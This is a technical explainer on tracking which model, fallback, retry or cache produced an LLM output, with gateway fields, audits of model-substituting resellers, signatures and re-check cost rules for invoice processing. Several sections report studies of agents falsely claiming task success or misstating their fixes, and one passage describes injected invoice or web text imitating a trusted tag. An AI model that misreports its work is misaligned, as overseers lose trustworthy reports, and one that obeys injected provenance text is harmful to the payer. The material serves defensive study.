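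The gateway of Vercel, a cloud hosting company, keeps a more detailed record, with the model, provider, outcome and times of each attempt. In an example from Vercel's *AI Gateway Model Fallbacks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fails at one provider after almost 16 seconds and at another after 0.3 seconds, and then Claude Opus 5 answers in 4.5 seconds. Portkey, another gateway, sends a retry count and a cache status that distinguishes exact matches from semantic ones.

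The table lists the main fields. A dash means that the company's documentation of these fields lists none for that purpose.

| Service | What answered | Fallback | Retries | Cached answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | `x-litellm-model-id` (header) | `x-litellm-attempted-fallbacks` (header) | `x-litellm-attempted-retries` (header) | – |
| Cloudflare | `cf-aig-step` (header) | `cf-aig-step` (header) | – | `cf-aig-cache-status` (header) |
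| OpenRouter | `model` (body) | `openrouter_metadata` (body, on request) | `openrouter_metadata` (body, on request) | `X-OpenRouter-Cache-Status` (header) |
| Vercel | `modelAttempts` (metadata) | `modelAttempts` (metadata) | `providerAttempts` (metadata) | – |
| Portkey | `x-portkey-last-used-option-index` (header) | `x-portkey-last-used-option-index` (header) | `x-portkey-retry-attempt-count` (header) | `x-portkey-cache-status` (header) |
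| Anthropic | `model` (body) | `fallback` block and `usage.iterations` (body) | – | – |

OpenAI's API also returns the answering model's name in the body's `model` field.

Some gateways deliberately withhold details. Haimaker's *Response headers* lists retry and fallback counts but says the company does not expose deployment identifiers or the provider's original headers. A program can tell from the counts that a substitute answered, but it must get the substitute's name elsewhere. LiteLLM, by contrast, passes on the provider's headers with a prefix marking their source.

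The same number can mean different things at different gateways. A retry count of 1 from Portkey means the gateway retried once. An `attempt` value of 1 from OpenRouter means the first attempt succeeded, and a step of 1 from Cloudflare means the second model answered. A harness that copied OpenRouter's value into a retry-count field would label every primary result as retried.

A gateway's count can also leave out attempts made by software beneath it. LiteLLM's v1.100.0 release notes describe a fault in requests to the model provider Cerebras. The gateway's router had set the client library's retries to zero, but the setting didn't reach the library, which used its default of two. The router's count probably missed those retries, because the library made them without going back through the router.

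### Answers sent as streams

When a server streams an answer, it sends the headers before the model has finished and can't change them afterwards. If the primary model fails halfway through and the gateway switches to the backup, the headers still describe the primary. HTTP allows extra fields after the body, called trailers, but much software ignores them. The dependable way to report a late switch is to send an event inside the stream.

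In Anthropic's API, if Fable 5 declines a request before writing anything, the API delays the first stream event until the substitute model takes over, and that event names the substitute. If Fable 5 declines partway through, the first event has already named Fable 5, so the program has to get the substitute's name from the `fallback` block at the point of the switch or from the list of attempts at the end of the stream. A program that reads the name only at the start would credit Fable 5 with text that another model finished.

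The list of attempts also identifies later answers in a conversation that come straight from the substitute model and have no `fallback` block. For these answers, the list contains an entry of type `fallback_message` but no entry for the requested model.

OpenRouter sends its routing record with the last piece of the stream. A program misses the record if it stops reading once it has the fields it needs, or if its connection drops before the end. The invoice company should therefore wait for the end of the stream before using any part of a reading, even though it loses the speed of streaming.

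### Answers from a cache

OpenRouter removes the routing record from every cached answer. The company says this keeps programs from acting on out-of-date routing details. But if a backup model wrote the stored answer, the cached copy lacks the record of the fallback, and the program must rely on the `model` field alone.

Unlike Cloudflare's gateway, OpenRouter sends the answer's age in a header. A program can subtract this age from the misleading creation time on a cached copy to find when the original was created. In OpenRouter's example, the copy has a creation time of 1746000012, in seconds since the start of 1970, and an age of 12 seconds, so the tag should record the original's time, 1746000000.

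The order of a gateway's components also affects whether answers get tagged. In Traefik's gateway, each request passes through a chain of components, and a cache hit returns immediately without calling the later ones. Traefik warns operators that a usage counter placed after the cache will never run on a hit. A component that writes tags would be skipped in the same way. Only fresh answers would then have tags, so a program that treated a missing tag as "primary" would mislabel every cached answer.

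### Client libraries and frameworks

Many client libraries convert a response into an object with a fixed set of fields and discard the rest. Test versions of the LiteLLM gateway added a `router_model_name` field to the response body to report which model had answered when the router chose one automatically. LiteLLM removed the field in version 1.100.0 because common libraries stripped it before it reached callers. Its replacement is a setting, off by default, that puts the answering model's name in the standard `model` field, which libraries keep. Attempt counts and cache hits have no standard field, so they can't be reported this way.

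Vercel's Python library, still a test version, can also leave out the routing details when it converts a message. The details remain in the raw response and in the gateway's logs, so a programmer who knows about the omission can still get them.

Even when the library keeps the record, the program may ignore it. Vercel's first example of a fallback request takes only the text from the result, as does OpenRouter's. Programmers copy examples like these, and because the code works, they have no reason to notice that it ignores the record.

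A missing record can look like a clean one. A script in Vercel's *How Do I Survive a Provider Outage?* prints every attempt but uses an empty list if the record is missing, so it would report "Survived. 0 models tried, 0 provider attempts." The sample in Vercel's *AI Gateway Provider Filtering, Ordering, and Sorting* is much safer because it prints "unknown" when it can't find the provider's name.

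Frameworks add another conversion on top of the library's. In a forum post, *LiteLLM Router in LangChain*, a developer describes running a LiteLLM router inside LangChain with GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the single name "medium". The traces in LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, lacked both the model's name and the cost, so the developer couldn't tell from them which model had answered. This is one person's report about one setup, and other frameworks do better. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool records which model served each answer when it uses Anthropic's fallback.

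### The next prompt

Even if the harness receives the whole tag, the next model gets only what the harness puts in its prompt. Chat APIs generally take a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and content, and have no separate field for where the content came from. The harness can write the tag into the message text, or keep it outside the prompt and act on it in ordinary code.

A tag in the text can disappear whenever a model rewrites that text. For example, the matching step might receive a reading with the note "from the backup model, after a failed check" and return "Invoice matches order 7731, amount correct". The reply may be accurate, but it omits the note, so the deciding step receives what looks like an ordinary match. Harnesses create the same risk when they shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary.

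If the harness keeps the tag outside the text, the wording of the reply doesn't matter. The harness can list the reading's identifier as a parent of the match, and the deciding step can use that identifier to look up the reading's tag.

Anthropic's `fallback` block has some protection against being dropped. A program that continues the conversation has to send the block back in its original position, because the API uses it to check the models' reasoning on either side. According to Anthropic, the API rejects a request that includes reasoning from both sides if the block is missing or has moved. A programmer who drops the block can therefore get an error and fix the mistake, whereas dropping an ordinary label causes no error. But the protection covers only that conversation, so when the harness copies the answer's text into a prompt for another model, no software checks that the block went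 with it.

### Tools and other agents

When a tool calls a model, the agent using the tool sees only the tool's result. Anthropic warns that the fallback setting on a request doesn't carry over to model calls made inside tools. Each of those calls needs its own setting, and the agent can tell whether a fallback was used only if the tool reports it.

In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool's author can put a provenance tag in the result's `_meta` field, which holds extra metadata, but the protocol doesn't require the receiving program to read the tag or show it to a model. The tag is safer in the result's structured content, because the author can publish a schema that makes it a required field. The protocol requires the server to follow its schema and recommends that the receiving program check results against it. If the program does check, a result without a tag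 fails validation instead of passing as complete.

The same version also lets a server ask the connected program to make a model call for it. The server can suggest a model, but the program decides which one to use, and its reply must name the model that answered. That field would reveal a substitution, but not whether the answer came from a cache or a retry.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, has open `metadata` fields on messages and on agents' outputs. The sender and receiver must agree on what to put in these fields, which they can do through an extension, a named addition to the protocol. An agent can declare that anyone who uses it must support a given extension. If the invoice company bought readings from another firm's agent, the two firms could define a required extension for provenance tags. Without such an agreement, the invoice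 company's software would probably ignore any tags the other agent sent.

### Traces

Many companies already record their model calls in traces. A trace records one request's path through a system. It is made up of spans, each describing a single operation with its start time, end time and other attributes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains widely used standards for traces, including conventions for generative AI.

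OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions separate the model requested from the model that responded, with `gpt-4` as an example of the first and `gpt-4-0613` as an example of the second. A difference between the names doesn't prove that a fallback occurred, since `gpt-4-0613` is a dated version of `gpt-4`. The names can also match after a real fallback, if a gateway has rewritten the name in the body and the tracing code reads it from there.

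When OpenTelemetry moved its attributes for generative AI to a separate repository, the list had no official attribute for a fallback, a retry or a gateway's cache hit. The list includes a count of input tokens read from a cache, but this refers to prompt caching. OpenTelemetry's general conventions for web requests include a count of resends, but it covers only those made by the client, not those a gateway makes further along.

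Vendors have filled the gap with their own attribute names. Future AGI's *What Is a Fallback Strategy for LLM APIs in 2026?* (2026) presents attributes such as `gen_ai.fallback.reason` and `gen_ai.fallback.hop` as OpenTelemetry attributes, but they aren't on the official list. TrueFoundry's gateway avoids this confusion by writing the official attributes and putting its own under a separate prefix, which it needs because concepts such as a semantic cache have no official equivalent. A monitoring program written for one vendor's names won't find the other's.

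The official names could also change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the convention for model calls as "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that a stable version had no public date.

In the usual setup, even a complete trace would not help the deciding step. The tracing code sends finished spans, often in batches, to a separate system where people look at them later. The payment may go out seconds after the invoice is read, before the span has arrived. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so the span for a particular invoice may never be stored. Traces are still useful for measuring how often the backup answers and how accurate it is.

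OpenTelemetry also has baggage, a set of named values that travels with a request from one service to the next. The harness could put a tag there, and the next service would receive it in time, but that service would still have to copy the tag into the prompt or act on it. Baggage can't bring the tag back from the gateway because it only travels forward with requests.

Looking up the record of a single answer is more practical. OpenRouter and Vercel give each answer an identifier that a program can use later to fetch details about it. The deciding step could look up those details before it pays, as long as the harness kept the identifier.

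### A wrapper that keeps output and tag together

A harness can prevent most of these losses by making every model call through one function that accepts and returns only tagged outputs. In this pseudocode, a `TaggedOutput` is an object that contains a text and its tag.

```
function call_model(model, instructions, inputs):
    for each item in inputs:
        if item is not a TaggedOutput:
            stop with error "input has no tag"

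    response = gateway.send(model, instructions, inputs)
    wait for the end of the response

    tag = {
        output_id:       original_id(response) or new_id(),
        model_requested: model,
        model_answered:  reported(response, "model"),
        fallback:        reported(response, "fallback"),
        cached:          reported(response, "cached"),
        gateway_retries: reported(response, "retries"),
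        generated_at:    time_written(response),
        output_hash:     hash(response.text),
        parents:         output_id of each item in inputs
    }

    save response.text and tag in one transaction
    return TaggedOutput(response.text, tag)
```

The check at the top rejects text that has no tag. The scanned invoice needs a tag too, so the program that receives it has to create one with the file's identifier. If a programmer later passes the text of a reading to the matching step without its tag, the call fails in the first test, before a real payment depends on it.

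The `reported` function converts each gateway's headers and fields into a common form, including attempt counts, which gateways calculate differently. It returns "unknown" if the gateway gives no value. `time_written` returns the current time for a new answer and the current time minus the age for a cached one. If the gateway reports a cache hit without an age, it returns "unknown".

A transaction is a database operation that saves everything or nothing. If the database fails, the function stops, so no reading can continue without a stored tag. An outage would also stop payments. That is acceptable for invoices that can wait a day, but a live chat service might do better to answer first and record the tag later.

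When the gateway doesn't report an original identifier, as with OpenRouter's cache, two cached copies of one reading will get different identifiers. But their hashes will match, and their times of generation will agree to within about a second. Together, these matches are good evidence that the copies come from the same reading.

A full version would also contain the harness's retry loop and acceptance test, so that the code that makes an attempt also records it. It would need a second function for changes to a text, such as reordering the parts of a date. That function would create a new output with a new hash and list the old output as its parent.

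llm-sdk's *Provider routing / fallback* documents a small library that already does part of this. Its calls return one object with the text, the name of the model that answered and a list of attempts. But the text is an ordinary string, so a caller can take it and leave the rest, and the library has no control over what the next step accepts. Most programming languages allow the same thing with a `TaggedOutput`, if someone is determined enough. The company can make it harder by keeping the text private to the object and letting only `call_model` and a few reviewed functions read it.

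## Whether a tag can be believed

The wrapper keeps a tag attached to its output, but it copies most of the tag's fields from the gateway's report. If the report gives false values for those fields, the tag will too.

How far to trust a tag depends on who wrote it, what they could observe, and whether they would gain from a false one. The least trustworthy tags come from a model describing itself, followed by an agent describing its own work. A gateway's tags are more trustworthy because it logs each attempt, and the provider's are more trustworthy still because it runs the model. An independent verifier has the least reason to mislead but usually has less information than the gateway or the provider. This order is only a rough guide, since a company has more reason to trust a gateway it runs itself than a provider it has never dealt with.

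### What a model can report about itself

The easiest way to get a tag is to ask the model to add its name and version to each answer. The model can base this tag only on its training and its prompt, which normally contain nothing about failed attempts or caches. If a gateway caches an answer that ends "first attempt, generated just now", every later copy ends with the same words.

Models are also poor at giving their own exact names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models through their APIs. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model name. Such answers would reveal a switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one, but not between two versions from the same company.

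Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked open models about their size and whether they were quantized, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The models were right less than 5% of the time. A one-line instruction telling them they were Llama, from Meta, usually made them give that false identity, and a dishonest gateway can easily add such a line. *STEMMA* (2026) found that a user's prompts can lead models to claim that another company made them even without such an instruction.

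### What an agent reports about its work

An agent also reports whether its work succeeded. One developer tested these reports with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each of which did four small browser tasks twenty times. After each of the 160 runs, a program compared the page with a success condition that the developer had fixed in advance and the agent never saw. The agents wrongly reported success in 91 runs and never reported failure. Another five runs reached the step limit without a report.

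The results depended heavily on the task. Both models always logged in correctly, but on a counting task they wrongly reported success in 38 of 40 runs. Eight combinations of model and task are too few to estimate a general rate, and the same person built the test and checked the results. In a separate condition, the developer cut off the login session halfway through, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may therefore report a failure if it is obvious enough.

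Larger studies found the same weakness in stronger models. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of the altered runs, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response with status 200, and stopped without checking the order.

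An agent that wrongly reports success often has evidence that it failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and claimed success after 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively. A check that used only the last images the agent had received caught most of these false claims.

An agent can also report its action correctly but misstate the effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

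None of these studies asked agents about fallbacks or caches, and several used deliberately difficult tasks. But the harness already logs every call, so nobody needs to ask the agent. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' progress reports are useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the only authority when trusted software events can supply the same information. Agents also sometimes leave these reports out. In one of the paper's set-ups, the software stopped 22.7% of runs because a required marker was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early.

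### Software faults and dishonest resellers

Ordinary code can write false tags too, as it did when Wu's assistant marked a rule's output as a model's. To look for such faults, the company can block the primary model in a test environment, send an invoice and check that the tag names the backup. It can then cause a cache hit, a timeout and a rejected answer, and check the tag each time.

This covers only the cases that someone thought to test, but comparing the tags with the provider's bill can reveal errors in others. If 980 readings are tagged as fresh results from the primary model and the provider charged for only 950 calls, at least 30 tags are wrong.

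The bill can't verify the tag when the same business writes both. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that a third-party gateway chooses the model, records the choice and charges for it. Unlike a provider that announces a switch, a dishonest reseller can serve a cheap model under the name of an expensive one and keep the difference in price.

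Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services resell access to leading models, often in regions the official providers don't serve, without documenting where the answers come from. The team found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, then tested eight models at each of three popular ones.

Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, it found a different model from the one advertised. Two supposed GPT-5 endpoints most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Other mismatches are harder to explain as a way to save money. For example, one supposed GPT-5-mini endpoint matched the larger GPT-5. On six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions.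 Those rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches, but this check covered only three of the eight models.

A tag with an accurate model name would not have revealed the largest drop in quality that the audit found. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The audit could not establish the cause, which might have been different settings or a hidden prompt.

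These results don't apply to gateways such as OpenRouter, which Zhang and colleagues excluded because they disclose their routing. *Forty Questions* (2026) is more reassuring, reporting that 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. Its method uses forty one-word answers to identify a model from 94 candidates and is right 92.5% of the time, so all four mismatches could be errors of the method.

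### How a statistical audit works

An auditor who can only send requests has to infer from the answers which model produced them. Model Equality Testing, an early method for this from 2024, collects answers from the suspect endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether answers within each set are more alike than answers from different sets. It repeats the measurement many times with the answers shuffled between the sets to estimate how large a difference chance could produce.

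Cai and colleagues showed how a provider could defeat the test. When quantized copies of large Llama models supplied only 20% of the answers, it detected them about as often as it raised false alarms. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing on quantized copies. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

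More recent audits are cheap and much more sensitive, at least when the substitute answers every request. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models asked to pick a random number or colour have consistent favourites. Their audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends five such prompts to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times each and counts the answers. These counts can serve for many audits.
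2. The auditor sends each prompt to the suspect endpoint 50 times.
3. For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a value *p*, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.
4. The auditor combines the five values and rejects the endpoint if the result is 5% or less.

The last step uses the formulas

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

A very small *p* produces a very large tangent, so one revealing prompt is enough to make the combined *p* small. If four prompts each give *p* = 0.5 and the fifth gives *p* = 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined *p* is about 0.005.

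More than 99.5% of the audit's decisions were right for the four models that Miao and colleagues analysed for cost. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the trusted counts cost at most $0.96 per model.

The audit also reacts to changed settings, so a rejection does not prove fraud. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit when a neutral persona or a long, neutral context was added, even though the right model was answering.

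Another difficulty is telling neighbouring versions apart. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identifies 51 models from sequences of whole numbers, with about 93% accuracy from a single answer. But it often mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the error rate rose from 57% with one answer to 78% with five.

### What an audit misses

Suppose a gateway sends 1% of the company's invoices to the backup model and tags every reading as primary. An audit with 250 requests would include, on average, two or three answers from the backup, each an ordinary number or colour.

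Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share of requests that a substitute answered. The company could compare this estimate with the share that a gateway tags as fallbacks. In simulations with an unknown substitute, the typical error was as high as 6 percentage points with 250 requests and just under 2 with 2,500, which is too large in both cases to distinguish a 1% share from zero.

Substitution at that rate would raise the invoice error rate only from 0.2% to about 0.23%. But the mislabelled readings would account for 13% of all errors, and the company couldn't pick them out for re-checking.

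Even a reliable audit covers an endpoint over a certain period, not a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes may serve a different model later. The company therefore shouldn't mark a reading as verified because its endpoint passed an audit last week.

An exact-match cache at the gateway answers fifty identical prompts with fifty copies of one answer, so the audit may reject the right model. If the auditor turns the cache off to avoid this, the endpoint can pass the audit while ordinary requests still get month-old answers.

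### Text that imitates a tag

A tag inside a prompt is text, so anyone who can get text into the prompt can imitate one. A dishonest supplier could print a line on an invoice saying that the primary model had read it and someone had confirmed the bank details. A web page that an agent retrieves could contain a similar line.

Special brackets around the genuine tags may not help much. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) studied the markers that separate a user's text from other parts of a conversation. When a passage's style conflicted with its marker, the style influenced the model's internal representation of the passage more than the marker did. A plain statement about who wrote the text could also influence that representation.

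It is better to store tags outside the text, where ordinary code can look them up before the payment is made. The supplier's printed line can't change the stored tag, because no program reads tags from the text.

This doesn't show that the stored tag is true. The printed line could also still influence a model that reads it, so the matching step might accept bank details it should have flagged.

### Signatures and replay

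A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a tag and whether anyone has altered it. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes such a system for model APIs. The caller can add a one-time random number, called a nonce, to the request. The service hashes the request and nonce together, hashes the response separately, signs both hashes, and returns the signature in a field outside the answer. The caller recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. For a provenance tag, the same signature would also have to cover the model's name and the time of generation.

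If a gateway changes the bank account in a reading, the output hash no longer matches, and if it alters the request on the way to the provider, the request hash doesn't match. If it replays a signed response from March, the nonce is wrong. A gateway might instead remove the signature and act as though the provider never sends one. Guan therefore lets callers mark the signature as required, so that an honest service returns an error if it can't sign. The caller should also reject any unsigned response, because a dishonest gateway could ignore that setting.

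The nonce also exposes a hidden cache at the gateway, because a stored response contains the nonce from an earlier request. A cache at the provider could still go undetected, since the provider could sign an old answer again with the new nonce. The time in the tag would then be accurate only if the provider recorded when the model wrote the answer, not when the provider signed it.

Guan states that a valid signature doesn't prove that an answer is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, that particular weights produced it, or that the signer was honest. A reseller can put a valid signature on a false model name. The provider's own signature, passed on unchanged by the gateway, is therefore stronger evidence than the gateway's.

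Signatures can also replace an agent's account of its actions. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a request signs a receipt recording the time, the result and hashes of the input and output. A bank's receipt would show that the bank had accepted a payment order, whatever the agent reported, but not that the payment was owed.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation ties an output to particular software. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it, so a remote user can check which program is running.

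Wang and Tian built a gateway this way. The client first sends a random challenge. The hardware returns a signed reply containing the challenge, the hash of the gateway's software and that software's public keys. The client checks the hash against a list of versions it accepts, then encrypts the request so that only this software can read it. It also sends rules with the request about which models may answer first, which failures permit a fallback, and how many attempts to allow. Once the response is complete, the software signs a hash of it and a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

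The company could require its gateway to try the primary model first and use the backup only if the primary times out. The client would then reject a record that shows an answer from the backup but no timeout by the primary, even though the backup is an approved model.

This record contains much of what a provenance tag needs. In controlled tests, the whole process added about 0.4 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the live test included no fallbacks. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens inside the provider. If the provider runs a smaller model under the primary's name, the gateway will sign a record that names the wrong model.

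Providers can close that gap by running the model itself in a trusted environment. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced Llama 3 8B's output per second by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The customer also needs a trustworthy source for the hash of the correct weights, and has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Checking the computation

A verifier with its own copy of the model can run the request again and compare the outputs, but they often don't match exactly because small rounding differences between runs can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even with random word choice turned off. *EigenAI* (2026) avoids this by fixing the software, the type of hardware and the random seed, so that a second run gives the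 same result. Other methods allow for small differences.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the model's internal activity as it generates text. Every 32 tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest values from the last layer as a polynomial. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it again, and checks that its values are close enough to the recorded ones.

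A provider could cheat by having a small model write the text and then running the large model over it once to create the record. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, makes this much harder. The provider and verifier use the same random seed, which leaves very little freedom in choosing each token, so more than 98% of tokens normally match. The verifier scores the rest by how far they are from its own choices. Their second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does, but requires less data to be sent.

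| Method | Extra data from the provider | Result in the researchers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | no false alarms or missed changes |
| Token-DiFR | none | near-perfect detection of 4-bit copies within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | often under 1 byte per token | near-perfect detection of 4-bit copies from 2 tokens |

TOPLOC takes about 0.26 milliseconds per token to create its record and 81 milliseconds to check it. It scored perfectly at detecting different models, altered prompts and one change of precision, but Ong and colleagues expect it to have trouble with 8-bit copies and slight changes to a prompt. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct, takes far longer. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer.

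Token-DiFR usually checks a batch of answers together, because one short answer contains too little evidence. If an invoice reading is 50 tokens long, 300 tokens is six readings. All these methods need the model's weights, so a customer can't use them on a closed model. The provider can still use them to find faults in its own servers. A customer can check an open model without a shared seed by turning off random word choice, but a dishonest provider could then serve the right model only for requests with that setting.

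An old answer from the right model can pass all these checks. If a gateway in November serves the primary model's answer from March with its original record, the verifier still gets a match because the primary model did produce it. The company can tell that the supplier's bank details in the answer are eight months old only from a generation time signed by a party it trusts.

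## Rules for accepting, re-checking or withholding a tagged result

When a result has a trustworthy tag, a downstream step can use the result, re-check it first, or withhold it until someone gets a better one. The best choice depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how good the available check is.

### When a re-check pays

If a result is right with probability p and acting on a wrong one causes a loss L, then using the result unchecked causes an average loss of (1 − p)L.

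A re-check costs c. It catches a share d of the wrong results and also flags a share f of the right ones by mistake. After a flag, the company redoes the step at a cost of r. If the redone result is always right, the average cost with a re-check is

c + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L] + pfr

This is lower than (1 − p)L when

(1 − p)d(L − r) > c + pfr

The left side is the expected saving from caught errors, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of redoing results that were already right.

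Suppose a wrong payment costs the invoice company €1,000, a re-check costs €2 and redoing a reading costs €5. The check catches 80% of misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of correct readings. A re-check is then worth its cost when 796(1 − p) > 2 + 0.25p, which means when p is below about 0.9972. The primary model's readings, at 0.998, are just reliable enough to use unchecked, but the backup's, at 0.97, need a check.

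The table shows the expected cost per thousand invoices when the backup reads fifty of them and every misreading would lead to a wrong payment.

| Policy | Re-checks | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | €3,400 |
| Check every reading | 1,000 | €2,943 |
| Check only the backup's readings | 50 | €2,318 |

Without tags, the company would have to treat every reading as 99.66% reliable. That is below the break-even point, so it would check them all. The tags let it skip 950 checks, which saves about €625.

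Manufacturers have long used a simpler version of this rule for incoming parts. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the tipping point proposed by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The buyer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that point, and none otherwise. For the invoices, the tipping point is 2/1,000, or 0.2%, the same as the primary model's error rate. Allowing for missed errors, false alarms and the cost of redoing a reading raises it to 0.28%.

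Papadakis, a manufacturing quality supervisor, notes that Deming's rule assumes a stable process, with no batches made while something was wrong. A stream of readings that switches between two models breaks that assumption. With tags, the company can apply the rule to each model separately.

### When even a passed check is not enough

Whether to accept or re-check a result can depend on the size of the possible loss, even if the result and its tag stay the same. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

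They prove that, under certain conditions, the best decision changes from proceeding to checking and then to declining without a check as the possible loss grows. An imperfect check misses some errors, so above a certain loss even a passed check leaves too much risk. Checking is then pointless because the agent would decline whatever the result.

If it costs €20 to have a person read an invoice without error, then with the earlier figures the best choice depends on the loss from a wrong payment as follows.

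| Reading | Use it | Re-check it | Send it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | under €1,400 | €1,400 to €44,000 | over €44,000 |
| Backup | under €100 | €100 to €2,900 | over €2,900 |

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in simulated environments. When they changed only the size of the loss, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. Its rate of harmful actions in the high-loss cases was 0%, compared with 64.2% for a version that ignored the loss. On the ToolSandbox benchmark, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. But the gate let an action go ahead in only 44% of cases. On a second benchmark, where they transferred only part of the system, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that the gate had approved.

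### Estimating p for each origin

The company can estimate p from its own records. The harness stores each reading's tag and later records whether the reading was correct, based on rejected payments, suppliers' complaints and reviewers' corrections. The share of correct readings among those with similar tags gives a first estimate of p.

That estimate is misleading when there are few records. If a new backup model gets its first 50 readings right, the raw share is 100%, and the company would stop checking it. Baudin recommends Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability that the next item is good as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s good items out of n. For the backup model, this gives 98.1%, so the checks continue. The model would need 352 correct readings in a row to pass the break-even point.

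The groups should reflect whatever affects reliability, including the model's version, the reason for a fallback and the attempt number. The attempt number matters because answers accepted on later attempts are more often wrong. But very narrow groups contain too few readings to estimate reliability, so the company may have to combine some.

Records also overstate a model's accuracy, because an unnoticed error counts as a correct reading. A person should therefore re-read a small random sample, including primary readings that the company would use unchecked under the rule. If the company only looked at readings it had already decided to check, it could miss a decline in the primary model for months. The company should also start a new count whenever a model's version changes.

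A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these records. In Wang and colleagues' data, confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 32 percentage points. Fitting the confidence estimates to past outcomes reduced the difference to about 8 points.

### Matching the re-check to the origin

A check is useful only if it can catch the kind of error that the origin makes likely.

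The natural way to check a fallback reading is to run the same scan on the primary model and compare the two readings field by field. This works once an outage has ended, but a person has to check a scan that was too long for the primary model or that a classifier blocked. The two models can also misread a smudged digit in the same way, which lowers d.

A cached fact needs to be re-checked at its source. Asking a second model whether an account number looks right won't reveal that the supplier changed banks last week, and sending the same question again may return the same cached copy. If each supplier changes its bank details every 200 days on average, the probability that a cached number is still valid falls below 0.9972 after about 14 hours. With the costs above, the company should look up any number older than that again before paying. If the number came from a semantic cache and 2% of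 that cache's matches are false, the company should check it regardless of its age.

A retried answer needs a different check from the one it has already passed. In the earlier example with smudged scans, about 60 in 1,000 readings accepted on the second attempt were wrong. All of them had passed the check on the line-item total, so running it again would catch none of them. A check with d at zero is never worth running. Comparing the account number with the supplier's previous payments could catch errors that the total check can't.

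*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for what remains after several independent checks. If a share ε of answers is wrong, and each check passes a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, the share of wrong answers among those that pass *t* checks is

εaᵗ / [εaᵗ + (1 − ε)(1 − b)ᵗ]

Of the second-attempt readings, 6% are wrong. If a check passes 20% of wrong readings and rejects 5% of right ones, one check reduces the share of wrong readings among those accepted to 1.3%, and a second reduces it to 0.28%. Together, the two checks also reject almost 10% of the right readings. If both compare the reading with the same supplier record, they aren't independent, and the second catches far fewer of the remaining errors.

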